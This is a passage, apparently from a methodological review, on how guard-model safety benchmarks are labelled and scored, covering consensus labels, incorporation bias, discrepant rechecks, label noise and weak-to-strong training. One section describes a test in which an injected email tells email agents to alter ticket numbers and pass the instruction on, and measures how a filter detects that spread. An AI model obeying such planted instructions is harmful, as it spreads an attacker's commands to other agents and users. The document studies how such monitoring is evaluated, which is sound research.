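*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many benchmark labels conflict with a different policy. In its system, one language model argues that a chatbot's response breaks written rules, another defends the response, and a third decides. The models receive relevant passages from the MLCommons standard and OpenAI's usage policies.

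The team reviewed items where CourtGuard's verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their sample of BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, and 14.44% in their sample of ToxicChat.

Some of these labels look like mistakes. For example, BeaverTails had an unsafe label on a factual description of foxglove that warned about its toxicity. But Suleymanov and colleagues say that a changed label does not mean the original benchmark was "wrong", and often the old and new labels measured different things. ToxicChat's labels concern what the user wrote, whereas CourtGuard evaluates the chatbot's response. Some ToxicChat items had an empty response, which can't harm anyone, so the label changed to safe even if the user's message was toxic. BeaverTails also has broad categories, such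 as controversial political topics, that don't match the MLCommons hazards.

The new labels can be disputed too. In one example from another benchmark, a user asked where to find "chop shops", which take apart stolen cars, and the chatbot suggested contacting the police, the vehicle licensing agency and local scrapyards. The audit changed the label from safe to unsafe, although referring the user to the police seems unlikely to help a car thief.

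The audit could only move labels towards CourtGuard's answers. One version of CourtGuard gained 14 percentage points of accuracy on each of the two benchmarks, almost exactly the share of labels that changed. Llama Guard 4 gained eight points on ToxicChat and 13 on BeaverTails, although its outputs stayed the same. On BeaverTails, WildGuard was five points ahead of that version of CourtGuard under the old labels, and the two tied at 89% under the new ones. The audit is therefore good evidence that a change of policy can alter a ranking, but weak evidence that CourtGuard is better than its rivals.

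The flip rates may underestimate how many labels conflict with the new policy, because the team did not audit items on which CourtGuard agreed with the benchmark. They may also overestimate it, because the auditors reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning, which could have swayed them. If the rates are roughly right, a panel that applied these policies perfectly would still contradict about one in seven labels in each sample.

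A further experiment changed only the policy. The same version of CourtGuard was right on 84.0% of items in the JailJudge benchmark with the MLCommons rules alone, and on 88.7% with OpenAI's usage policies added.

### Do shared categories solve the problem?

The usual remedy is for everyone to adopt the same categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues that verdicts can be compared across systems when they are based on a public standard, but not when they are based on a home-made taxonomy. The argument is good, and the therapy study shows what happens without a common standard. Yet the paper's own classifier reduces the 12 hazards in the public standard AILuminate to seven categories, partly because some had too little public training data. It combines privacy and intellectual property, so its results can't be compared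 with those of a system that reports the two separately.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* provides a better test. It merged nine datasets into GuardZoo's 15 categories and gave every item a new label, because translating the old labels "introduces mismatch and noise". It then measured guard models before and after training them on the new labels. It kept two of the original datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, out of training to use as a separate test.

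| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | F1 after training | F1 on the two held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 70.0% | 88.2% | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 76.1% | 89.0% | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 63.7% | 88.6% | 90.9 | 65.6 |

The models' accuracy differed by up to 12.4 points before training and by less than one point afterwards. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from differences in policy or from unfamiliar kinds of text, rather than from lasting differences in ability. This supports the case for shared categories.

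*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* labelled the held-out items with the same 15 categories, but all three models did much worse on them, and Qwen3Guard fell far behind the other two. A lower share of unsafe items could reduce every model's F1, but it would not explain why models with nearly equal scores on familiar sources were almost 30 points apart on new ones. Models that learn to apply a list of categories the same way to one kind of text can still differ in how they apply it to another.

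Classifiers that share a category may still define it differently. According to Egal and Taskin, Llama Guard's "Specialized Advice" category covers any response that contains specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Suleymanov and colleagues gave one of their models a version of the MLCommons rules that forbids such advice only if it lacks a clear disclaimer. A response that recommends a treatment and tells the user to see a doctor would be unsafe under the first definition and safe under the second, though both belong to the MLCommons family.

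Even when models receive the same written policy, they may not follow it. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a set of rules and items that broke at least one of them. The experimenters then deleted the broken rules, so the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. Guard models may learn during training what usually counts as harmful and then rely on that more than on the instructions.

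*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image classifiers apply the policy they are given. It shows a model the same image under two policies that require different answers, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores zero, even if it is accurate on an ordinary benchmark. A builder could use such pairs to check classifiers before combining their outputs.

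Tan and colleagues came close to this approach for their Singapore classifier. They wrote a detailed policy, compared six language models with six human annotators, and chose the three models that best matched the annotators. Those models labelled the training data under the policy, and the team discarded items on which the models disagreed. The labels may still contain errors that all three models share, and people elsewhere may reject the policy's treatment of sexuality. But anyone can read the policy to see what "unsafe" was supposed to mean, which is not possible when a label comes from three classifiers with different lists.

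## What does a benchmark labelled this way measure?

A benchmark with consensus labels measures how closely a system's labels match the consensus of the existing classifiers. Its scores reflect real accuracy if the consensus is nearly always right, and its rankings can still be correct if the systems repeat the consensus's mistakes about equally often. Otherwise, the benchmark can rank a less accurate system above a more accurate one.

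### A copy and a perfect classifier

Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are harmful. The consensus flags 160 of them, along with 40 benign items, so it is right on 920 items (92%). Someone then scores three systems against the consensus labels. The first copies the consensus exactly. The second copies it but also flags 20 of the harmful items the consensus missed. The third makes no mistakes.

| System | F1 against the consensus | F1 against the truth |
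|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Copy with 20 corrections | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Perfect classifier | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The perfect classifier flags all 200 harmful items, but the consensus flagged only 160 of those. The benchmark counts the other 40 as false flags. It also counts as misses the 40 benign items that the consensus flagged. The classifier's F1 is therefore 2 × 160 / (200 + 200) = 0.80.

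The benchmark ranks the three systems in the reverse of their true order. A developer who fixed 20 mistakes would see the score fall and might undo the fixes.

### Bounds on true accuracy

Knowing how often the consensus is right limits how far a score can mislead. Let *a* be the share of items on which a system matches the consensus, *c* the share on which the consensus is right, and *x* the share on which both hold. The system is right on the items in *x*. It is also right wherever it differs from a consensus that is wrong, because a safe-or-unsafe question has only two answers. Those items make up a share of 1 − *a* − *c* + *x*, so

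true accuracy = 1 − *a* − *c* + 2*x*.

The overlap *x* cannot be larger than *a* or *c*, and it cannot be smaller than *a* + *c* − 1. If *a* + *c* is at least 1, then

*a* + *c* − 1 ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *c*|.

Suppose the classifiers' consensus is right on 92% of items. If System A matches the consensus on 95% of items, A's true accuracy is between 87% and 97%. If System B matches it on 90%, B's true accuracy is between 82% and 98%. A's range falls entirely within B's, so the agreement scores don't determine which system is more accurate.

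System B could easily be more accurate than system A despite scoring lower on the benchmark. Suppose the consensus is right on 920 of 1,000 items and wrong on 80. Both systems match it on 880 of the 920, but on the other 80, A repeats the mistake 70 times and B repeats it 20 times. A then matches the consensus on 950 items and is right on 890, while B matches it on 900 and is right on 940. A therefore scores five percentage points higher on the benchmark, although its accuracy is five points lower.

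For any two systems,

true lead = benchmark lead − 2 × (difference in the share of items on which they repeat the consensus's mistakes).

If two systems repeat the consensus labels' mistakes equally often, the benchmark ranks them correctly and measures the gap between them correctly. This is the best argument for using such a benchmark, and the assumption is reasonable for systems with similar training. If nothing is known about how often each system repeats the mistakes, only a lead on the benchmark of more than twice the consensus's error rate guarantees the ranking. For a consensus that is right 92% of the time, that threshold is 16 points, while leading guard models often differ by only a few.

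A very high score is itself a warning sign. A perfect classifier would score 92% on this benchmark, so A can score 95% only by repeating the consensus's mistakes on at least 3% of the items.

### When the voters take the test

Medical researchers call a related problem *incorporation bias*, which arises when a test contributes to the reference standard used to judge it. For example, a blood test will look accurate if doctors consult its result before settling on the diagnosis that counts as correct. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) uses the term in discussing AI guardrails.

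In a panel of three independent voters that are each right 80% of the time, all three agree on 52% of items. On the other 48%, any given voter is in the majority two-thirds of the time. Each voter therefore matches the majority label on 0.52 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 84% of items, although it is right on only 80%.

An independent classifier outside the vote that is also right 80% of the time scores much lower. The majority is right on 89.6% of items, so the outside classifier agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of them. It would need to be right about 93% of the time to tie with the voters.

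A model that did not vote on the labels still gets part of the voters' advantage if it shares their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers as the answer key.

Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used Perspective API to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Some researchers have used Perspective both to label training data and to score the resulting models, as in DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. A model that learns Perspective's mistakes this way is not penalised for them. The scores are still useful to a publisher who runs Perspective and wants fewer flags, but they are weak evidence that the text is less harmful.

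### SafeAtlas-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues used the votes of three guard models to label the requests and responses in SafeAtlas-VL, and held back 5,000 items as a benchmark called SafeAtlas-Bench. They scored two of the voters on it, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, but not the third, Qwen3Guard, which cannot read images. They also scored their own model, SafeAtlas Guard, which they had trained on the votes.

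The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, on the benchmark's 2,000 requests and 2,000 responses. The last two columns give averages on tests from other datasets.

| Model | Role in the labels | Requests | Responses | Other input tests | Other response tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard (8B) | trained on the votes | 95.4 | 93.2 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | voter | 86.1 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 62.8 |
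| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | voter | 61.1 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | none | 85.9 | 80.3 | 78.3 | 69.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | none | 84.5 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 73.9 |

SafeAtlas Guard's lead over the best other model is larger on its own benchmark than on tests from other datasets. The lead is 9.3 points versus 2.3 for requests, and 7.4 versus 3.8 for responses. Even the smaller leads may overstate its advantage, because four of the seven other tests come from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, the two datasets that the team used to calibrate its labels.

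The voters show no such advantage. Llama Guard 4 does worse than several models that had no part in the labelling, and the larger GuardReasoner-VL scores lower than the smaller one on responses. The scoring rule probably explains some of this, because a voter's advantage depends on how the benchmark turns votes into labels. The benchmark treats the middle level, "boundary uncertain", as unsafe, so a voter that rated those items safe is marked wrong, even though its vote helped to place them at that level. Disputed items also seem to be common. If the team drew equally from all five levels, the voters disagreed on 60% of the requests and responses.

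The model trained on the votes learned both the rule and the voters' habits. It matched the benchmark's exact level on 71.5% of items and came within one level on 96.6%. In a separate sample, the SafeAtlas labels exactly matched human ratings on only 52.5% of items. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that SafeAtlas-Bench partly measures how well a model predicts the results of the labelling procedure.

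### Aegis2.0 and WildGuard

WildGuard influenced Aegis2.0 less directly. It did not vote on the response labels, but Ghosh and colleagues chose the three voters because their labels resembled WildGuard's. This could favour WildGuard on the Aegis2.0 responses, where it does score well. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the following F1 scores for responses.

| Test set | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | WildGuard's lead |
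|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| **Aegis2.0** | **83.2** | **66.1** | **17.1** |
| BeaverTails | 84.4 | 67.9 | 16.5 |
| WildGuard's test set | 75.4 | 69.5 | 5.9 |
| XSTest | 94.7 | 89.8 | 4.9 |
| HarmBench | 86.3 | 84.5 | 1.8 |
| "Think" | 71.4 | 72.0 | −0.6 |

WildGuard leads by almost as much on BeaverTails, which has human labels, and by more on SafeRLHF. The choice of voters therefore cannot fully explain its lead on Aegis2.0, and may not explain any of it. WildGuard could be better than Llama Guard 3 at classifying this kind of response, or its policy could be closer to those of all three datasets.

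The two models tie on "Think", a set of reasoning traces and responses that the Qwen team labelled by hand. The tie is compatible with a small bias in Aegis2.0, but reasoning traces are unusual, and WildGuard may just handle them less well.

NemoGuard's scores are more suggestive. Nvidia made both this guard model and Aegis2.0. NemoGuard scores 4.4 points higher than WildGuard on Aegis2.0 but 5.9 points lower on BeaverTails. Labelling habits it shares with Nvidia could explain this pattern, but so could a shared written policy.

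People could settle the question by relabelling the responses that the three models voted on. If WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 then shrank, the choice of voting models had inflated it.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Developers who distrust a benchmark's labels often review the items their own system was marked wrong on. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis*. A laboratory compares a new test with an older one, runs a third, better test on only the samples where the two disagree, and recalculates the new test's accuracy. It never retests the samples that both tests got wrong.

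The earlier example of systems A and B applies even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. A disagreed with the consensus on 50 items and was right on 10 of them, while B disagreed on 100 and was right on 60.

| System | Score against the consensus | Score after the recheck | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 96% | 89% |
| B | 90% | 96% | 94% |

If the reviewer is accurate, this kind of recheck can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. The new score exceeds the true accuracy by the share of items that both the system and the label get wrong, which is 7% for A and 2% for B. The recheck moved B's score closer to the truth and A's further away, and made the two systems look equally good.

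*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a large recheck of this kind. Its developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard model disagreed with the labels of English benchmarks. They judged 731 of these (51.5%) to be benchmark errors, 648 to be mistakes by the model and 41 to be ambiguous. After the corrections, the smaller version's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953, and the share of harmful prompts it missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

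The developers blamed the label for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false flags. Some of the corrections are convincing, such as those for requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination. Others depend on the policy. One prompt asked in Spanish how to "stalk" a photo on Facebook, and the developers called it safe because looking at public photos is legal. A benchmark with a stricter rule on harassment could reasonably label it unsafe. The developers judged every case by HaloGuard's own rules, so the new scores measure how well the model follows those rules.

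*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected scores a "conservative lower bound" because the developers left ambiguous failures as errors and did not review every failure. That reasoning is fair for the failures, but it ignores the much larger group of prompts on which the model and the label agreed. If the published rates come from pooled counts, they imply that the benchmarks had about two "safe" prompts for every "harmful" one. In that case, if 3% of the prompts that both the model and the label called safe were really harmful, the corrected miss rate would be about 8.7% rather than 3.1%, which would cancel most of the improvement.

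One of the corrected figures is also hard to reproduce. The false-flag rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, although the developers confirmed that 97% of the false flags were real mistakes. They attribute the fall to the larger number of safe prompts after relabelling, but with the same pooled counts, that increase would lower the rate only to about 4.0%.

The review is still useful for finding bad labels and deciding what to fix in the model. *HaloGuard 1.0* also uses uncorrected scores when it compares the model with its rivals, which is fair because nobody rechecked the rivals' failures. Reviewing a random sample of agreed items in the same way would have shown how many shared errors remained, both in this review and in the CourtGuard audit by Suleymanov and colleagues.

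### Criterion contamination

A system can gain an unfair advantage even if it never voted and its developers never touched the labels. This happens if the system and the labels both respond to the same surface feature. Xiao calls it *criterion contamination*, a term from psychological testing, and defines it by three conditions:

1. the evaluation uses a substitute label in place of the real target;
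2. the substitute label correlates with a surface feature that drives the system's score;
3. the substitute label sometimes differs from the real target.

Xiao's example is DonkeyRail, a public filter meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents that handle email. It compares the wording of an agent's reply with the emails the agent has read, and raises an alert if they are too similar. The labels in a stored test set of 2,995 replies recorded only whether each reply contained a fixed phrase about roleplay. On this set, DonkeyRail had an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The high score is to be expected, because a filter that measures copied wording will do well at detecting a copied phrase.

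Xiao then tested for the behaviour itself. An email told an agent to add seven to a ticket number and to pass the instruction on. Two more agents then worked in sequence, each given a new ticket number and the previous agent's reply. A reply counted as spreading the instruction only if both later agents correctly added seven to their ticket numbers. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of 72 replies met this standard.

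DonkeyRail missed eight of the 19 at its default threshold. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 that correctly quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request. Its AUC on the 72 replies was 0.72. None of them contained the roleplay phrase, so the old labelling rule would have marked them all as clean.

The two test sets differed in the kinds of messages they contained as well as in their labels, so the fall from 0.998 to 0.72 does not measure the effect of the labels alone, as Xiao acknowledges. The sample was also small, with 19 positive replies from a single type of attack. The stronger evidence is that the filter flagged every correctly completed quotation, which shows that it was detecting copying.

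Xiao also proves that a perfect AUC on substitute labels guarantees nothing about the real target without further assumptions. The proof imagines a system whose scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a substitute label that is positive whenever the score is above one half. The AUC on that label is 1. Now let the real target equal the substitute label with probability *p*, at random, and be its opposite otherwise. The AUC on the real target is

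*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*,

which can be any value from 0 up to 1. (Xiao uses a slightly different construction for 1 itself.) The result sounds more alarming than it is for a carefully labelled benchmark, because *p* is also the share of labels that are right. An AUC near zero requires labels that are nearly all wrong. In this construction, labels that were right 92% of the time would give an AUC of 0.92. The proof does show that the benchmark score cannot reveal *p*. Someone has to measure both labels on the same items.

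If the classifiers that vote on the labels rely on certain keywords, they will tend to flag items that contain them. A new classifier that relies on the same keywords will then score well on the benchmark, no matter which company built it.

### Benchmarks that keep only unanimous items

Keeping only examples on which every classifier agrees should make the labels more accurate, but it also changes what the benchmark tests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied this filter in *ForeSight* to evaluate a system that uses a chatbot's internal state after its first token (a word or piece of a word) to predict whether the response will be harmful. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 answered prompts from five safety datasets. Three other language models judged each complete response, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed.

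| Source of prompts | Llama 3.1 responses dropped | Qwen3 responses dropped |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 122 of 550 (22%) | 83 of 550 (15%) |
| S-Eval | 208 of 1,000 (21%) | 118 of 1,000 (12%) |
| CatQA | 142 of 550 (26%) | 37 of 550 (7%) |
| ToxicChat | 236 of 731 (32%) | 115 of 731 (16%) |
| WildJailbreak | 144 of 650 (22%) | 116 of 660 (18%) |

The responses dropped because classifiers disagreed on them are probably harder than the rest, so scores on the remainder will tend to be too high. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the undisputed ToxicChat responses from Llama 3.1 and 65% of the disputed ones. It would score 95% on the filtered benchmark but be right on about 85% of all the responses.

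The filter can also remove most of the harmful material. Of Qwen3's 550 responses to HarmEval, 92 were flagged by at least one judge, but only nine by all three. A majority rule would have marked 46 of the 550 as harmful (8.4%). The filter kept the 467 responses on which all three judges agreed, and nine of those were marked harmful (1.9%).

With so few harmful responses, the scores are very unstable. The largest lead in the study was on Qwen3's HarmEval responses, where ForeSight's F1 was 83.1 and that of the next best system, Llama Guard 3, was 56.6. If F1 is the average of separate scores for the harmful and safe classes, these figures fit a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful. Both systems would have caught that response, and ForeSight would have wrongly flagged one safe response and Llama Guard 3 nine. The difference in false flags is real, but one harmful response is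 too few to estimate how often either system would miss harmful responses.

Filtering also makes it impossible to evaluate the judges on their original task. Every judge agrees with every label that survives, so each would score 100% if it reread the full responses and gave the same answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues did compare the three judges with ForeSight, but gave them only the user's prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 29 to 74. These scores measure how well a judge can predict, from the start of a response, the verdict it helped give on the full text. They don't show how well it recognises harm in a finished response.

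The team examined the disputed responses separately. ForeSight tended to give higher risk scores to responses flagged by two judges than to those flagged by one, but the average rank correlation was a modest 0.34. If a benchmark reported results for disputed and undisputed items side by side, readers who look only at the main scores would see this weakness.

### When a voter changes

Benchmark scores are comparable over time only if the scoring standard stays the same. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, is a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective API scored the sentences before September 2020, and researchers also use it to score the text that each new model writes in response. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same sentences to Perspective again in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs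 for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

The number of prompts that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper reports 49%), although the text had not changed. Only 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic. When the sentences were chosen for the dataset, 25,000 of them scored above 0.75 on Perspective's 0-to-1 scale. In 2023, only 5,228 did.

The new scores may have been better. Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to correct its biases, and some of the prompts may have been mislabelled originally. The change is still a problem for a benchmark, because researchers compared new models, scored by the new version, with published results scored by the old one. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity published only a few months earlier, its average worst-case toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%.

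The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford, listed toxicity results for 37 language models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic text fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had similar scores. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so the leaderboard was more reliable at the top than in the middle.

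Rescoring only part of a benchmark also distorts its results. Researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the 2020 labels for the prompts while scoring the models' text with the current version of the classifier. This made models look less toxic than they did when one version scored both, because many of the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 were mild by the newer standard.

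Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers rescore all published outputs before comparing them with new ones. They also suggest that leaderboards keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to detect unannounced changes in scoring. Neither will be possible with Perspective after it closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement.

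After Perspective closes, researchers can keep using the labels stored in ToxicChat, but they will not be able to rerun Perspective to check the ones it supplied. RealToxicityPrompts needs a classifier to score each new model's text, so without Perspective, new results will not be directly comparable with the published ones. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers against these scores, but they cannot use the archive to score new text. A benchmark labelled by the votes of downloadable models can avoid the problem if its builders record the exact versions and settings.

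## Can a model trained on the votes outperform the voters?

A model trained on classifier votes can outperform the voters if their mistakes follow no pattern it can learn, or if it has learned enough about the subject from other data to give the right answer where their labels are wrong. It will probably repeat mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as flagging every slur, because it can learn the rule from the labels.

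### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels in a dataset *label noise*, and distinguish three kinds by what the error rate depends on:

- *Uniform noise* affects every item equally. A software fault that swapped "safe" and "unsafe" on a random 5% of posts would produce it.
- *Class-dependent noise* has one rate for harmful items and another for benign ones. Voters might miss a random 20% of threats and flag a random 5% of harmless posts.
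- *Item-dependent noise* varies with the content of the item. Voters might flag every benign post that contains a slur and pass every other benign post.

A model can average out uniform and class-dependent noise because it learns from many similar posts at once. Suppose that a share η of the posts of some kind are harmful, and that the voters miss a share α of the harmful ones and flag a share β of the benign ones. The share they label unsafe is then

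β + (1 − α − β)η.

If α + β is below 1, this share rises with η, so a model that learns the share will rank posts correctly by how likely they are to be harmful. If α and β are both below one half and each kind of post is either always harmful or always benign, a cutoff of one half will also label every post correctly.

Borderline posts are harder to classify because the right cutoff depends on the noise in the votes. Uniform noise leaves it at one half, but class-dependent noise moves it to (1 − α + β)/2. If voters miss 20% of harmful posts (α) and flag 5% of benign ones (β), the cutoff is 42.5%. To find the cutoff, a developer has to estimate both error rates. The model also needs many examples of each kind of post, and training has to stop before the model memorises individual labels.

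### A thousand counter-speech posts

Suppose the voters randomly flag 200 of 1,000 benign posts that challenge hate speech, so their labels are 80% accurate on these posts. Nothing in the text distinguishes the flagged posts from the rest, so a model trained on the labels estimates a 20% chance that any such post is labeled "unsafe". It therefore classifies all 1,000 as safe, which is 100% accurate.

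Now suppose the voters flag every post containing a slur, and 200 of the 1,000 posts quote one. The labels are again 80% accurate, but every error can be predicted from the text. The model learns that counter-speech is safe unless it contains a slur, and repeats all 200 mistakes. Training it on more posts labelled by the same voters would only strengthen the pattern.

The labels alone don't show that these are mistakes. If a forum banned slurs in any context, perfectly accurate voters would label the posts the same way. An "unsafe" share of 100% fits the formula equally well whether all these posts are harmful under the policy (η = 1) or all are benign and the voters always flag them (η = 0, β = 1). Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as a written policy, human judgements of some of the posts, or knowledge that the model gained from other text.

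### Why automatic cleaning misses learned errors

Developers often try to find wrong labels automatically by looking for items where a model confidently disagrees with the label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used version:

1. Train a model on the labels in rounds, so that it scores each item without having trained on it.
2. For each class, average the model's probability for that class over the items that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
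3. Mark a label as an error if the model's probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
4. Remove the marked items and train again.

The method assumes class-dependent noise. If we add 1,000 harmful posts with correct labels to the example and the 200 wrong flags are random, an ideal model gives each counter-speech post an 80% chance of a "safe" label. The threshold for "safe" is also 80%, so all 200 wrongly flagged posts reach it and the method finds every error.

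When the flags follow the slur rule, the model gives the 200 posts almost no chance of a "safe" label, so none reaches the threshold and the method keeps every wrong label. Scoring each post with a model that did not train on it doesn't help, because the labels that model did train on follow the same rule. The Qwen team trained on one half of its data to correct the other. This has a similar weakness if the same error appears in both halves, although the team's larger teacher model may have caught some of these errors.

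Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method finds all label errors under certain conditions, including limits on how much the model's probabilities can differ from the true noise rates. They acknowledge that without a condition like this, nobody can tell label errors from model errors.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to search for label errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Five paid workers then reviewed each suspect label (or each in a sample, for the two largest sets) and confirmed an average of 51% as errors. Based on these confirmed errors, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches.

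Experts also reviewed about 1,900 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, including 1,000 that the method had not marked. They found a problem with 41% of the marked photographs and 16% of the unmarked ones. Since the method had marked only 11% of ImageNet, most of the problems were among the unmarked photographs, and the estimated error rate rose from 6% to about 20%.

In many of these, the given label was right but a second one also applied. If only wrong labels count, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%, and the method had marked about a third of those errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar mismatch between the errors that confident learning finds and those that people recognise in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

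Northcutt and colleagues also found signs that stronger image models had learned the label errors. On mislabelled ImageNet photographs with a clear correction, NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers used ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18, to find the suspect photographs and generate the proposed corrections. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged.

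### When students beat their teachers

The case for optimism rests on what a model learned before it saw the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new items. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. A second copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels, gave a ceiling. They measured success as

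share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

Student models nearly always outperformed their teacher models, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. In predicting which chatbot response people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Predicting preferences is the closest of the three tasks to judging whether a response is harmful.

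Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, the reverse of the pattern in ImageNet. A likely reason is that the ImageNet models learned their task mainly from its labels, while the language models had already learned much from other text and trained only briefly on their teachers' labels.

Longer training can undo this advantage. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that the teacher's errors limit the student and that too much training on the teacher's labels worsens the student's performance.

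Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helped less, or hurt performance, when the teacher and student were close in ability.

A student model can start out less accurate than its teacher and end up more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested 12 student-teacher pairs on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training, and their smaller but specially trained teachers averaged 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels and 86.3% after training on correct labels. Training on the teachers' labels therefore closed about 46% of the gap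 between the teachers' accuracy and what the students achieved with correct labels.

Students gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. The students drew on both sources of knowledge:

- On items that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time.
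- On items that only the teacher got right, it was right 42.2% of the time.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically how a student can outperform its teacher in a simple model. The student learns the easy, task-specific features from its teacher and relies on its earlier training for harder features that the teacher cannot represent.

A developer should therefore prefer a student whose errors differ from the voters'. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so such a student may become harder to find as models improve.

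### Errors that are easy to imitate

An experiment by Burns and colleagues closely resembles the two counter-speech cases. They trained simple classifiers on science questions, using numerical features taken from a language model. The teacher had only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's judgements, including its errors, and it barely improved on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

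They also made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the teacher's answer to each question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding confidence helped little, since the share still fell from around 80% to about 5%.

A slur or a stock jailbreak phrase is a similarly easy cue for a safety classifier. Keywords are the best-established cause of shared errors among these classifiers, so some of the errors that voting doesn't remove may also be among the easiest for a new model to learn.

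### Training only on labels that teachers agree on

Using a unanimity filter to remove doubtful labels before training may not solve the problem. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested a version of this filter on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. Some students trained on a random selection of a weak teacher's labels, and others only on labels that two weak teachers agreed on. The researchers also trained a small network, which they call a *trust function*, to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label was right.

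| Student | Before training | Random labels | Labels both teachers gave | Labels chosen by trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 (7B) | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
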